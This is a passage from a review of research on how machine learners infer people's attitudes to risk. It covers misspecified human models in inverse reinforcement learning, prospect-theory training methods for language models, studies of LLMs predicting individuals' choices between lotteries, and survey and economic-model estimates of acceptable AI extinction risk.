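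In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained only 0.3% of the information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the learner gained about half of that information.

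The one exception was a bias that Chan and colleagues based on prospect theory. It included loss aversion and curvature but no probability weighting, and it made the reward harder to infer at every strength they tried. The two most informative biases both distorted probabilities. One was optimism, and the other, at its most informative setting, made the human treat chances of 90% and 10% as about 55% and 45%. That human's choices depend heavily on outcomes that a rational person would nearly ignore, which probably makes it easier to see how much the human values them. An inverse-S weighting function might help a learner in a similar way, though Chan and colleagues did not test one.

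This benefit requires the right model of the human. When the learner assumed that a biased human was merely noisy, its conclusions were often worse than its starting guess. It usually did much better when it knew the kind of bias, even without knowing its strength. For learning risk attitudes, this suggests that including a weighting function with an approximate γ is better than leaving it out.

### How a small error can become a large one

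No model of human choice will ever be exact, so a learner is useful only if small errors in its model lead to small errors in the reward it infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers.

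Their example has a single action, a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter that determines whether the human prefers low or high numbers. The learner sees one action near 1 and infers a preference for high numbers. But a human who strongly prefers low numbers may be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in one extremely narrow interval that contains the observed action. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes the human's overall behaviour. Yet if so, the observed action is strong evidence that the human prefers low numbers.

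Hong and colleagues consider this kind of human contrived, and proved a more reassuring result for ordinary ones. They measured the error in the learner's model by its divergence, which is zero if the model gives every choice the right probability and grows as its predictions get worse. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The main condition is that c is above zero, which roughly requires that raising the reward for an option never makes the human less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but their results matched the bound's predictions for several simulated biases, including short-sightedness and overconfidence about the outcomes of one's actions.

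The bound is less helpful for risk attitudes. With one-prize lotteries, the power and the weighting function can change together without affecting the fit, so a learner that estimates both has a c of zero and the bound doesn't apply. Long ridges in the likelihood make c small and the bound loose. Ignoring probability weighting is also a sizable error. In the earlier choice between $12 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, the person took the lottery 86% of the time, but the model without weighting predicted 4%. The divergence is about 2.3, compared with about 0.01 if the model had predicted 80%.

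Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors in the reward by squared distance. Tripling every reward can produce a large distance without changing which action is best, while changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 produces almost none, even though it reverses the person's goal. They instead use a measure that is 0 when two reward functions rank all ways of acting identically and 1 when they are exact opposites. They call a model of the human robust only if every reward function a learner could infer with it is within a set distance of the true one.

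Skalse and Abate conclude that, by this standard, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined which errors each standard model can tolerate, but it could only class two reward functions as equivalent or not equivalent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how much of the error designers have to remove before a learner's conclusions become accurate.

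The two groups' results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error under conditions that may fail. Which result is more relevant depends on how the system will be used. A bound on the average error may be enough for film recommendations, but the stricter guarantee matters more to someone who hands over their retirement savings, because they get only one outcome.

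Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a game of landing a spacecraft, and combined their play into a single model of human behaviour. The more closely the learner's assumptions matched this behaviour, the more accurately it inferred where the players were trying to land. The researchers could check these inferences because the game fixed the landing site. They could not have checked an inferred risk attitude this way, because an experimenter cannot set how much a player dislikes losses.

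### Learners that choose their own questions

Most of these learners could use only the choices the human happened to make. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) presents a learner, intended for automated investment advice, that picks each question based on the earlier answers. It starts with a list of candidate risk attitudes, each specifying how bad the various outcomes are and how much extra weight the worst ones get.

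For example, two candidates might both judge an option by adding a quarter of its average loss to three quarters of its average loss in the worst cases. The first looks at the worst 20% of cases and the second at the worst 50%. The learner could ask the client to choose between a 15% chance of losing $100 and a 40% chance of losing $50:

| Candidate | 15% chance of losing $100 | 40% chance of losing $50 | Predicted choice |
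|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% of cases | 60.00 | 42.50 | 40% chance of losing $50 |
| Worst 50% of cases | 26.25 | 35.00 | 15% chance of losing $100 |

A client who accepts the 15% chance of losing $100 has acted as the second candidate predicts. The learner then lowers the first candidate's probability according to how much worse the choice is than the alternative under that candidate, which is 0.175 when losses are scaled to run from 0 to 1. It multiplies the probability by e^(−k × 0.175), where k sets how fast it learns, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At k = 4, the value Cheng and colleagues used in their main simulations, this choice halves the odds of the first candidate against the second.

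A useful question needs at least three different outcomes. If the only possibilities are losing $100 and losing nothing, every candidate predicts that the client will pick the option with the smaller chance of loss, so the answer can't distinguish between them. Cheng and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, and under some technical conditions, for any two candidates there is a question on which their predictions differ. So if the right candidate is on the list and the client never makes a mistake, the learner will eventually find that candidate, even with random questions.

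With 36 candidates, the learner took up to 5,000 rounds to settle on one when questions were random. It needed far fewer when it chose the questions on which the leading candidates' predictions differed most. With a higher k, the learner becomes confident sooner but may settle on the wrong candidate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the true attitude is missing from the list of candidates. With well-chosen questions, the learner settled on the nearest candidate as the true one, while random questions left it undecided. The nearest candidate was very close in their test, but it might not be for a typical participant in the 1992 study, because every candidate gives extra weight to bad outcomes and none gives extra weight to unlikely good ones. The learner could classify someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets as simply cautious, and the adviser would not be able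 to detect the error from the learner's final probabilities.

### Programmed humans who follow the learner's model

In nearly all these simulations, the successful learner used the same kind of model as the programmed human. Tung and colleagues' prospect-theory learner, for instance, used the same formulas as the two distorted humans and only had to estimate the parameter values. Its success shows that it can find good actions when prospect theory is true, but laboratory evidence is divided on whether the theory describes real people well enough.

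A learner can have the lowest regret and still be wrong about why the human acts as they do. A good test would be to simulate Wilcox's example of someone whose changing utility function looks like probability weighting. A prospect-theory learner might well predict this person's choices better than a learner that assumes a single fixed utility function, but it would wrongly infer probability weighting. An adviser who relied on that inference would then try to correct a bias the person doesn't have.

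Programmed humans are also more consistent than real ones. Shah and colleagues assumed that a human plans the same way in every similar task, but acknowledged that real people's biases probably differ between tasks. The meta-analysis of 812 estimates suggests that even the layout of a question can change how strongly people respond to probabilities. Cheng and colleagues' simulated clients never made a mistake, whereas real people often change their answers when they see a question again.

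Simulations provide stronger evidence when a learner fails than when it succeeds, because a learner that can't recover the values of a simulated human who behaves as it assumes is unlikely to do better with a real one. Designers could also make the test harder by simulating humans who don't fit any of the learners' models, for example by changing γ with the format of the question or moving the reference point after a loss. They could then measure how much each wrong assumption distorts the learner's estimates before deciding which ones to investigate with real people.

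## Studies of machines learning from real people's risky choices

Researchers who test learning systems on real people usually check something observable, such as whether the system predicts a person's next choice. A system can pass such a test without being able to determine what it should choose on that person's behalf.

### Drivers and a robot arm

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) ran an early study of this kind, *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping would make them late and cost them a fine. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Participants sometimes saw this figure, sometimes saw how many earlier cars had met a red light, and sometimes had to guess.

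Most participants stopped in every condition. Stopping had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 95%, but not when it was 5%. Kwon and colleagues fitted the choices with a noisy-rational model, which applies the logistic rule to expected rewards, and a model that uses cumulative prospect theory. The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but the prospect-theory model fitted much better at 5%.

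The noisy-rational model had almost no chance of winning at 5%. Its only parameter is the amount of noise, and at any noise level it assigns a probability of at most 50% to the option with the lower average reward. When most people choose that option, the model's best possible prediction is an even split. The result therefore shows that people weren't simply maximising their average reward, but it doesn't show why.

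Several explanations fit. With the 1992 parameters, a driver would accept a fine of up to about $41 to avoid a 5% chance of the $500 ticket, although that risk costs $25 on average. A driver who weights the chance proportionally would accept the same fine if losses are raised to the power 1.2, so that each further dollar lost hurts slightly more than the last. Some participants may also have disliked running a red light regardless of the money at stake, which neither model includes.

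Kwon and colleagues then had people stack cups together with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 on average. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower, and ten people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted. It got in the way less when it used the prospect-theory model, and the pair finished sooner. Participants felt they worked more efficiently with the robot when it used the prospect-theory model, but their preference for it was not quite statistically significant.

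The cup choices are even weaker evidence of probability weighting than the driving choices. Under expected utility, anyone whose utility function has a power below 0.97 prefers 20 certain points to a 20% chance of 105. The 1992 parameters predict the opposite choice, because they overweight the 20% chance and make the unstable tower worth about 23 points. The robot's success shows that a flexible model can fit cautious choices, but a model with curved utility and no weighting might have worked just as well.

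To stay out of someone's way, a robot only needs to predict what they will do. Suppose the person leaves and asks the robot to build the next 100 towers alone. Stable towers would earn 2,000 points. Unstable towers would earn 2,100 on average but have a 46% chance of earning less than 2,000. Kwon and colleagues call the stable choice suboptimal, and they had encouraged participants to earn as many points as possible. Even so, accurately predicting that the person would build stable towers is not enough to decide whether the robot should do the same.

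### Balloons and shopping histories

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard test of risk-taking in which people inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds 10 points, but the balloon may burst and wipe out the points earned on it. The bursting point was equally likely to be anywhere from the first pump to the 128th, but the 23 students who took part did not know this. Stopping after 64 pumps would have earned the most on average, but the students stopped after an average of 29.

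The learner used 11 features to explain the students' behaviour, such as the number of pumps so far and whether the previous balloon had burst at the same point. Students who took more risks seemed to respond mainly to the current number of pumps, and more cautious students to earlier outcomes. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half, where it predicted the behaviour of the less cautious students better. They did not compare it with any rival model, and acknowledge that 30 balloons per student were too few to fit it to individual students.

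Learning a reward function in this way can also confuse what people want with what they believe. One person might always stop after 29 pumps because they know the true odds and are extremely risk-averse, with a utility power of 0.29. Another might stop there because they care only about their average points and believe that balloons always burst within 58 pumps. If an assistant told both people the true odds, only the second would change their behaviour, from 29 pumps to 64.

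Shopping records contain far more choices, but the lotteries in them are less clear. *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2020) treats each product as a lottery over star ratings. If a fifth of the ratings are one star, for example, a new buyer faces roughly a 20% chance of a one-star experience. Ratings above the buyer's reference point count as gains and ratings below it as losses, in proportion to the price. The program learns the reference point, utility curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting from what people bought or rated.

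Ge and colleagues tested the program on six datasets, including Amazon purchases and film ratings. They hid each person's latest item among 100 others that the person had not bought or rated, and had the program rank all 101. It beat four other recommenders on every dataset, with a standard ranking score 3% to 9% higher than the best of them. This validates the recommendations, but nobody measured the shoppers' attitudes to risk. Three of the datasets did not include prices, so Ge and colleagues gave every item in them the same price.

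The estimated parameters may not describe risk attitudes at all. The model gives each combination of person and product its own utility curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. A reader who loves crime novels and hates cookery books could therefore appear to have a different attitude to risk for each. For Amazon's films and television, the model has about 11.7 million parameters and only 727,000 recorded transactions, although a penalty on large parameter values limits how freely the parameters can vary.

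Ge and colleagues concluded that shoppers weight probabilities differently because the rankings became much worse when they removed the weighting function. But removing it also removed two of the five sets of parameters that adapt to each person and product. For films and television, the reduced program did worse than its simplest rival, which ignores risk, so the weighting function had probably been storing information about ordinary tastes.

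### Hundreds of thousands of choices between gambles

Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argued that people's choices are so noisy that standard machine learning needs very large samples to predict them. They released a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 decision problems. In an earlier competition with only 210 pairs of gambles for training, fairly generic machine-learning models had outperformed psychological theories. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) concludes that, with enough data, machine learning can produce better forward models (models that predict what people will do), and that psychological theory will probably improve them further.

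In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to implement and compare theories of how people choose between gambles. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that this work shows how well various theories fit, but provides no way to learn how a particular individual decides. For example, if people choose a gamble over a sure amount 60% of the time, each person might choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always choose it and the rest never. The two cases call for different advice to individuals, but a network that learns only the overall percentage cannot distinguish them.

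Models that work very differently can predict choices equally well, so predictive accuracy is also weak evidence that a model reasons as people do. Cousins and colleagues studied choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependants and ignore how many. A neural network may learn to reproduce this shortcut in a form that people inspecting the network can't see. Cousins and colleagues built models from simple rules of this kind and found that they predicted choices at least as well as earlier models.

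If a network could predict perfectly how an average person would choose between any two lotteries, researchers could use its predictions to answer the chained questions of the tradeoff method, without tiring participants, and derive a utility function and a weighting function. If rank-dependent utility holds, these functions would correctly describe the average chooser. They would not show whether the weighting was a mistake, because data on choices alone do not show this. More general models of behaviour, the subject of *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), have the same limitation if they learn only from what people do.

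### Prospect theory as a training method

Developers also train language models on people's judgments, and two of their methods borrow formulas from prospect theory. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, in 2024. It needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. For every reply, the program compares the model in training with a reference copy:

z = ln(probability of the reply in the new model / its probability in the reference model)

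In KTO, z replaces money in the value function. If training has doubled the probability of a reply, z is 0.69. Training is meant to push z above a reference point for good replies and below it for bad ones.

In KTO, a "gain" is a change in how likely the model is to write something, and no user wins or loses anything. The people who label the replies never choose between lotteries, and labeling a reply good or bad doesn't show how they would weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. KTO may still train models effectively, but researchers cannot use its formula to estimate a user's loss aversion, λ.

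KTO also leaves out probability weighting, which Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add in *Humanline*. They argue that people overestimate how often a model will produce extremely good or bad outputs, and that training should use outputs about as often as people think they occur. Their method modifies existing training methods by regularly updating the reference model during training. It also keeps the ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give each token (a word or piece of a word) between 0.22 and 4.48.

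The method saves a lot of computation. Models usually learn best from replies they have just generated, but generating and scoring these is slow. In tests of instruction following with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on fresh replies gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set. With the two changes, the fixed set worked as well as fresh replies. In mathematics, a smaller model reached about 59% accuracy whether it generated new answers at every step or, with the changes, only every 64 steps.

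These results do not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Liu and colleagues assume that people misperceive a model's possible outputs in the same way that they distort probabilities of winning money. They consider the real misperception intractable to measure over so many outputs. They use one setting for everyone and leave open whether γ should vary between people. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which involves no probability weighting. The method also succeeded in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of the reader's attitude to risk, which is another reason to doubt that it works by capturing human risk perception.

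### Matching an invented person

A language model might instead learn about a user's attitude to risk from a description of the user. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested two small models on a larger language model's descriptions of 200 imaginary men and 200 imaginary women. When they asked for a label, Llama 3 labeled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. This gap of 70 percentage points looks more like a stereotype than an inference about individuals, although earlier research finds that women are more cautious on average.

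The differences almost vanished when the models acted as each person and compared lotteries with sure amounts. Llama's answers implied a power of 1.22 for gains for both men and women, so both came out as risk-seeking. Its λ was about 0.5 for both, so losses counted about half as much as gains. The other model, OLMo 2, valued every lottery at close to its average payout, with hardly any difference between men and women.

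Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models to prefer statements that suited each imaginary person's attitude, such as a liking for safe investments. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, training raised Llama's λ from 0.32 to 0.55. This is the right direction, but a λ below 1 still makes losses count for less than gains, and the power for gains stayed at about 1.21. Each person's supposed attitude came from labels the models had given earlier, and neither the training nor the test used real people's choices. The improvement therefore shows only that the models became more consistent with descriptions and stereotypes.

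### Predicting a real person's choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a more convincing test with 267 adults in the United States. Each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 similar choices. The experimenters paid out one randomly selected decision, which either the participant or an agent had made. They gave different information to Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time, and had it predict the second set of choices:

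| Basis for the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude with instructions it had written from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with the 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

As few as two choices, if they were not too easy, helped Claude as much as the written instructions. Ellis and Huang found similar results with GPT-5.4. The instructions were less useful mainly because people struggled to put their attitudes into words. They used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude's versions, which more often used "expected" and "value".

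Participants whose first choices violated expected utility more often were harder to predict. Each additional violation reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points when Claude predicted from their instructions and by less than 3 when it predicted from their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only has to describe how they value money, while someone who follows prospect theory must also describe how they weight probabilities.

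It is unclear whether Claude recognised any probability weighting. The expected-utility model, which has none, and a model based on prospect theory both predicted about as well as Claude. Thirteen choices are also too few to estimate a weighting function precisely. An agent could therefore reach 74% by learning roughly how cautious a person is, without knowing whether the caution comes from the curvature of their utility function or from probability weighting.

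Claude made different predictions from the choices than from the written instructions in a quarter of cases. One of the two predictions must be right each time, so the gap of 3 percentage points in overall accuracy means that the prediction from the choices was right in about 56% of these cases. But when Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in only 49% of the cases where its own two predictions differed.

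Judged by how well it predicted people's choices, Claude relied too much on the instructions. But a person may write down the rule they want the agent to follow and then break it themselves. Suppose someone tells the agent always to take the higher average payment but later chooses $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30, which averages $24. An agent that took the gamble for them would fail Ellis and Huang's test, even though it followed their instruction. Finding out whether the person would rather keep the rule or the choice would require showing them the conflict, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did.

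Participants could not reliably tell which kind of information served them better. Excluding ties, 56% delegated to the version of Claude that predicted their choices more accurately, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### Learning through conversation

People are more likely to tell an assistant about their finances than to answer a series of questions about lotteries. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had participants play one of three investors while a small Llama model interviewed them. Each investor had three preferences, such as a willingness to accept short-term swings in value. The experimenters had written these preferences, so they could check the model's conclusions against them.

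For the conservative investor, the model identified 82% of the preferences on average, compared with 89% for a human expert. For the risk-taking investor, it identified only 53%, where guessing would have given 50%, while the expert again reached 89%. Some participants confused terms such as growth stocks and value stocks, and the model sometimes attributed preferences to them that they had not expressed.

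These errors affected the advice. Participants discussed four shares with the model and ranked them. When the model had identified more than half of the investor's preferences, participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with an expert's. Otherwise the correlation was −0.23, worse than the 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor. Participants nevertheless placed about equal trust in advisers with and without this information.

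More capable models could identify preferences more accurately and still give bad advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based investment advice mainly on the risk tolerance clients reported, and largely ignored their age, income and when they would need the money. Investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. An assistant that relied on these reports could therefore encourage people to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

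If a user says little, the assistant has to rely on its own assumptions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tend to choose the option with the highest average payoff. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models set up to answer as particular people would, and found that in one set of tasks they behaved more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory than like humans. A cautious user who gives such a model little information could receive advice suited to someone with no risk aversion.

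Longer interviews may reduce this problem. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model was given transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a general social survey with a normalised accuracy of 0.83, but their decisions in economic games with an accuracy of only 0.66. With only demographic details, it reached 0.74 on the survey, so much of the 0.83 did not depend on the interviews.

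*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality traits. Many models had low average errors, but their predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone. A fair test of whether an assistant has learned a user's attitude to risk therefore has to subtract the accuracy it could reach without any information about that user. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, subtracting this leaves 9 of the 74 percentage points.

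## Attitudes toward unlikely and extreme outcomes of AI

Nearly all the estimates in earlier sections come from choices with stated odds and prizes that one person could collect and spend. A catastrophe caused by AI is different because experts disagree widely about its probability, everyone would suffer the loss together, and nobody has lived through one and learned from it. An enormous gain from AI, such as a doubling of the human lifespan, would also be shared, uncertain and unprecedented. To find out how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for such a gain, a researcher has to extrapolate from smaller choices or ask people directly.

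The probability of an extreme AI outcome is harder to establish than that of other kinds of danger. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, based on counts of past deaths, but they point out that many important risks are unique and have no such record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies this objection to AI and questions whether any specific estimate in the public debate is justified well enough to guide policy.

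### Weights beyond the data

Suppose a learner has measured someone's weighting function well at ordinary probabilities and now wants the weight of a very small one. With γ at 0.61, the Tversky-Kahneman formula and Prelec's one-parameter formula (with its exponent also at 0.61) almost coincide at 10%. They separate quickly below that:

| Chance | Tversky-Kahneman weight | Prelec weight | Prelec weight as a multiple |
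|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.190 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.079 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.021 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00022 | 0.0070 | 32 |

Tversky and Kahneman's students never saw a chance below 1%, so the last two rows depend entirely on the choice of formula. A person with a linear value function would pay about $360 under the first formula and about $2,080 under the second to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $10. For a 10% chance of the same loss, they would pay $18,600 under the first and $19,000 under the second, so an experimenter would need very precise answers to tell the formulas apart.

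Both formulas may also be wrong for very small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance gives it a weight of zero, which neither formula allows at any γ above zero. A researcher could not detect this from the person's answers about 10% chances.

### Percentages and odds

People's judgments of the probability of an AI catastrophe are as unstable as the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.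 The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates online. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to the specialists' estimates. The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people again, showing them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

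For AI, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that rate, avoiding a 2% risk of death is worth $200,000 per person, and avoiding a 1 in 30 million risk is worth 33 cents.

The second survey changed both the scale and the examples, so it can't show which change caused the drop. In percentages, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%. Few people who think extinction very unlikely would write that many zeros, and the rest may write 1% or 2% instead. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She said she had to be an optimist and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at maybe 15%.

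The examples probably pulled answers the other way. When the institute removed the rarest ones in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk is very low. Readers may also misinterpret the "1 in X" form. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), they may take 1 in 700 for a larger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

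The second answer may be the more considered one, since people had more information when they gave it, and one exchange in the interview offers some support for this. Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at about 1 in 50,000. But this is one person answering one question that can be checked against death records, and Karger says researchers have very little evidence on how accurately people forecast rare events in any format.

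Wording can affect specialists' estimates too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The higher figure came from the narrower question, about humans failing to control AI, even though a catastrophe is at least as likely as any one of the ways it could happen. Different researchers answered the two versions, which may explain part of the gap. When Karger was interviewed, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on its specialists or superforecasters.

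Estimates also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. This figure isn't comparable with the 2%, because the attendees had chosen to come and were asked a different question. Most of the public has encountered the subject through percentages. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people learned in September 2026 that leading researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

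A learner could try to avoid relying on stated probabilities by watching what people give up to reduce the risk. But when probabilities are tiny, it is especially hard to separate how likely people think an outcome is from how much weight they give that probability. Suppose someone's choices imply a decision weight of 0.0034 for extinction. They would believe the chance is 1 in 30 million under Prelec's formula, but about 1 in 11,000 under the Tversky-Kahneman formula.

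### Asking about benefits and catastrophe together

Surveys about AI usually ask about benefits and risks separately. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of Americans rated AI's risks for society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. These ratings don't show how large a chance of catastrophe someone in the last group would accept for those benefits, which could be 5% or less than one in a million.

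*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closer to measuring a trade-off between risk and benefit. Participants read statements such as "AI raises living standards" and rated each on six-point scales for how likely, risky, useful and positive overall it was. Researchers can use such ratings to estimate how much perceived risk lowers people's overall opinion and how much perceived benefit raises it. But a point on a scale from "low-risk" to "high-risk" has no fixed probability, so researchers can't work out from the results what chance of disaster people would accept.

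Newer polls mostly concern policy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. This is strong support for caution, but it doesn't show how much growth voters would give up for it or how much longer they would wait for cures.

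An Australian survey comes closest to measuring acceptable risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation, and that current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than that, based on expert assessments. Flying is a familiar comparison, as lightning was in the institute's survey, and a different comparison might have produced a different standard. People can also expect AI to be as safe as flying without having considered what AI developers would have to give up to achieve it.

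None of these results comes from an experiment in which people chose between a stated benefit from AI and a stated chance of catastrophe. Such experiments seem to be very rare, so the best available figures for this trade-off come from economic models in which the researcher assumes an attitude to risk.

### How much risk growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for every year it runs, but each year it runs brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

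The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth. In the United States, a typical estimate is $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption. Society should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth per year / extinction risk per year

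With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on utility curvature, which is one minus the power, as in the meta-analysis of 812 estimates. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic and the value of a year of life grows only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. At a curvature of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At a curvature of 3 the total risk is 2%, and the same equation gives about 8% at 1.5.

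The judged probability matters just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5. A year of life is worth more than that for every curvature in Jones's table, so the best choice is not to use the AI at all. At a curvature of 1, doubling the estimated risk cuts the recommended use of AI from 40 years to none. Probability judgments that differ by a factor of 600,000 depending on how the question is asked are a poor input for this calculation.

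Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when society adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI would deliver:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and a doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption and a doubled lifespan |
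|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when curvature is above 1. At a curvature of 2, if an average American's life today has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth could improve that life by at most a sixth. Ordinary growth would deliver part of this improvement anyway. At a curvature of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and the model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result Jones calls unappealing.

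Longer lives avoid the ceiling, since they trade one risk of death against another. Someone who does not value greater wealth may still accept a sizeable chance of dying now for the prospect of living to 200. Valuing future people can make this effect even larger. When Jones discounted the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption and a doubled lifespan rose to about 91% at curvatures of 2 and 3, because all later generations would live longer too. For infinite consumption alone, discounting less reduced the acceptable risk to 3% at a curvature of 2 and 1% at a curvature of 3.

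### What a biased estimate would do

Laboratory estimates of curvature, which averaged 0.33 in the meta-analysis, are far below the range in Jones's table. In the first model, with a yearly risk of 1%, a curvature of 0.33 means society should never stop using the AI, because the utility of consumption keeps growing faster than the chance of survival falls. The total probability of extinction would then approach 100%.

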